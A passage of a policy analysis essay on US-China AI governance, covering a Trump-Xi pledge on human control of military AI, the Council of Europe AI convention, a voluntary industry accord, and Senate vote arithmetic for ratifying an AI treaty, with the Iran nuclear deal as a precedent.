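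The first version would require real changes to how modern navies defend themselves, and neither government has announced any. The second would require almost no change, because no government is known to have planned to let a computer start a war. Bessent also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition over AI, which fits the second version better. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

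Trump promised more broadly on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The promise was still a change of tone from September, when Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

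Trump and Xi's next chance to define the guardrails is the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami, which WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Trump said in early December that Xi would attend, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A text that defined an "incident" and named the officials at each end of the channel would be modest, but it would go further than anything the two governments have published.

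### A treaty with few demands, and a pledge by companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written a treaty on AI that is meant to be legally binding. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day.

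The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. That threshold is low, and no single state can stop the convention from taking effect. A year after it opened for signature, the convention had more than a dozen signatures but no ratifications. The delay doesn't necessarily mean that governments oppose it, since they often change their own laws before they ratify.

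The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's main obligations and taking "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. For example, if a company's hiring software discriminates, one country might pass a law that lets rejected applicants sue while another might issue guidance and fund research, and both could claim to have met their obligation.

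This choice makes the convention easier to join for countries that dislike regulating companies, but weakens it for frontier AI, because private companies build most of the leading models. Parties don't have to apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it excludes national defence altogether. It also largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use. A developer could therefore train a dangerous model in private without most of the obligations applying.

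The convention has no inspectors. Parties must set up independent oversight at home and report to one another on what they have done. These gaps are not failures by the convention's own standard, because it was never meant to slow AI development. But it leaves much for each state to decide, which weakens it as evidence that states will accept binding limits on AI.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge on internal controls and outside audits. It applies directly to the companies that build the most capable models, but nobody can take them to court for breaking it. It also contains no commitments to China or from Chinese companies.

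The accord could still help an international agreement indirectly. Triolo's first requirement for the incident channel was a domestic reporting system, and outside auditors might discover incidents that a company had missed or hidden. But a company that feared embarrassment could leave a voluntary scheme just when its information was most needed, so a law would be a better basis for warning China.

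### What Beijing says it wants

China set out its general position in October 2023 in its Global AI Governance Initiative. It holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold other countries back. It also supports human control of AI and a larger role for the United Nations. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly based in Shanghai.

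These principles would allow a common limit unless it preserved the American lead, but they are far from an offer to slow down. In Shenzhen, Xi asked for communication and coordination against safety risks, and China can do both without restraining any of its developers.

China might be asking for equal rights only because it is behind, and might care less about them if it took the lead. But the demand also fits its behaviour on other subjects. Both governments' lists from September describe the relationship in terms of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the tariff cuts cover the same value of goods on each side. An AI limit would be more likely to win Beijing's consent if its terms were visibly equal, even if the real burdens differed.

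Approval at home is unlikely to be the main obstacle for China. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would hold the formal vote, but it is very unlikely to reject a treaty that the Communist Party's leaders wanted. Xi can therefore promise ratification more credibly than Trump can.

### Counting senators

The US Senate that sits from January 2027 will reportedly have 56 Democrats. If all 100 senators vote and every Democrat supports an AI treaty, it will still need 11 of the other 44 to reach the required 67 votes. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would still have needed Republican votes if the election had gone somewhat differently.

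Five earlier treaty votes show how much Republican support a new treaty might get. The last column shows how many of 44 senators would vote yes at each earlier treaty's rate of Republican support.

| Treaty | Result | Republicans in favour | Share of Republican senators | Equivalent among 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Approved | 29 | 53% | 23 |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | Rejected | 4 | 7% | 3 |
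| New START, 2010 | Approved | 13 | 31% | 14 |
| Disabilities convention, 2012 | Rejected | 8 | 17% | 7 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | Approved | 21 | 42% | 18 |

An AI treaty with as much Republican support as New START would pass with three votes to spare, but one with as much as the disabilities convention would fall four votes short. The two treaties with the most Republican votes, on chemical weapons and refrigerants, both had strong support from American industry. Industry might well be divided over AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for limits but Nvidia and Meta have been much less supportive.

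These figures also depend on every Democrat voting yes, which is doubtful. Some might think the treaty too weak, and others might distrust China or object to whatever it received in return. If four Democrats voted no, the treaty would need 15 Republicans, one more than would vote yes at the New START share.

Public opinion might help a treaty win votes. In the October 2026 poll, eight times as many Americans thought AI was developing too fast as thought it was developing too slowly. KJZZ also reports that in the midterm elections, voters of both parties opposed the unlimited growth of data centres. But voters who oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use do not necessarily support a treaty with China, and a senator could satisfy them by blocking a building permit.

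The Senate can vote on a treaty only if the President submits one. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so he will be in office for the new Senate's entire two years. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to approve talks with China, but he also told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". These judgements are consistent, because a leader who expects to win loses nothing by talking but could lose a great deal by accepting a limit.

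If Trump changed his mind, he might win the 11 Republicans more easily than a Democratic president would. Republican senators would be less afraid of being called weak on China when following their own party's president. His trade agreement with Mexico and Canada also won bipartisan support, passing the Senate by 89 votes to 10 in January 2020 after changes negotiated with House Democrats. But that agreement promised gains to many American exporters, which a limit on AI might not do.

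### Going around the Senate

Congress approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada through ordinary legislation, not as a treaty, and an AI agreement could take the same route. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate on a bill, so a united group of 56 Democrats would need four Republicans instead of the 11 a treaty would require. Based on the figures in the table, they would get enough votes even if Republicans supported the bill at the same rate as the disabilities convention.

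This route still requires the President's support. He has to negotiate the agreement, and if he vetoed the legislation, two-thirds of each house would have to vote to override him. Senators might also insist on a treaty, as they have for arms control.

Congress could also regulate American developers without any international agreement. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar to ban superintelligence would do this. Congress can urge a president to seek matching limits abroad and can make an American limit depend on what other countries do, but it cannot itself negotiate with China. A ban on American companies would leave Chinese ones free to continue unless China passed its own ban or the law prompted talks that led to one.

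The quickest route is another political commitment, which the President can make alone. The nuclear deal with Iran shows what such a commitment can achieve and how it can end. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. For 15 years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons, or keep more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. International inspectors would monitor its facilities.

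Unlike the AI agreements, the Iran deal required substantial changes in behavior. Iran took about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, out of use. It also shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled a reactor core with concrete. Political commitments can therefore require a great deal, at least when one side badly wants what the other offers.

President Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, and it would almost certainly have failed if he had. Congress instead passed a law that gave it time to review the deal and vote to disapprove it. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two fewer than needed. The deal survived with the support of 42 senators, while a treaty would have needed 67.

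The 25 votes that the Iran nuclear deal lacked for ratification as a treaty mattered later. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel an unratified agreement unilaterally. Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019 and by 2021 was enriching some uranium to 60%. China was also a party to the deal, so its officials have seen a US president abandon a political commitment.

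A treaty would have been only somewhat safer. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 by large majorities, and later presidents left both without asking the Senate. Still, those treaties lasted about 30 years, while the United States observed the Iran deal for little more than two years after it took effect. Part of the difference may be that presidents submit only treaties that already have support from both parties. An agreement that can win 67 votes has fewer opponents from the start, whatever its legal form.

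If Trump and Xi made a political commitment to limit AI in January 2027, a new American president could abandon it two years later. A developer that expected this could spend those two years preparing to race. Legislation would help, because a statute requiring American companies to undergo audits or observe a limit would stay in force until Congress changed it, even if a president left the agreement with China.

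Negotiators can also reduce what each side would lose if the other left the agreement. Iran gave up uranium that would take years to replace, while the United States could restore its sanctions within months. An AI developer that stops a training run can usually restart it, so if two governments each paused their developers, both could reverse the pause about equally easily.
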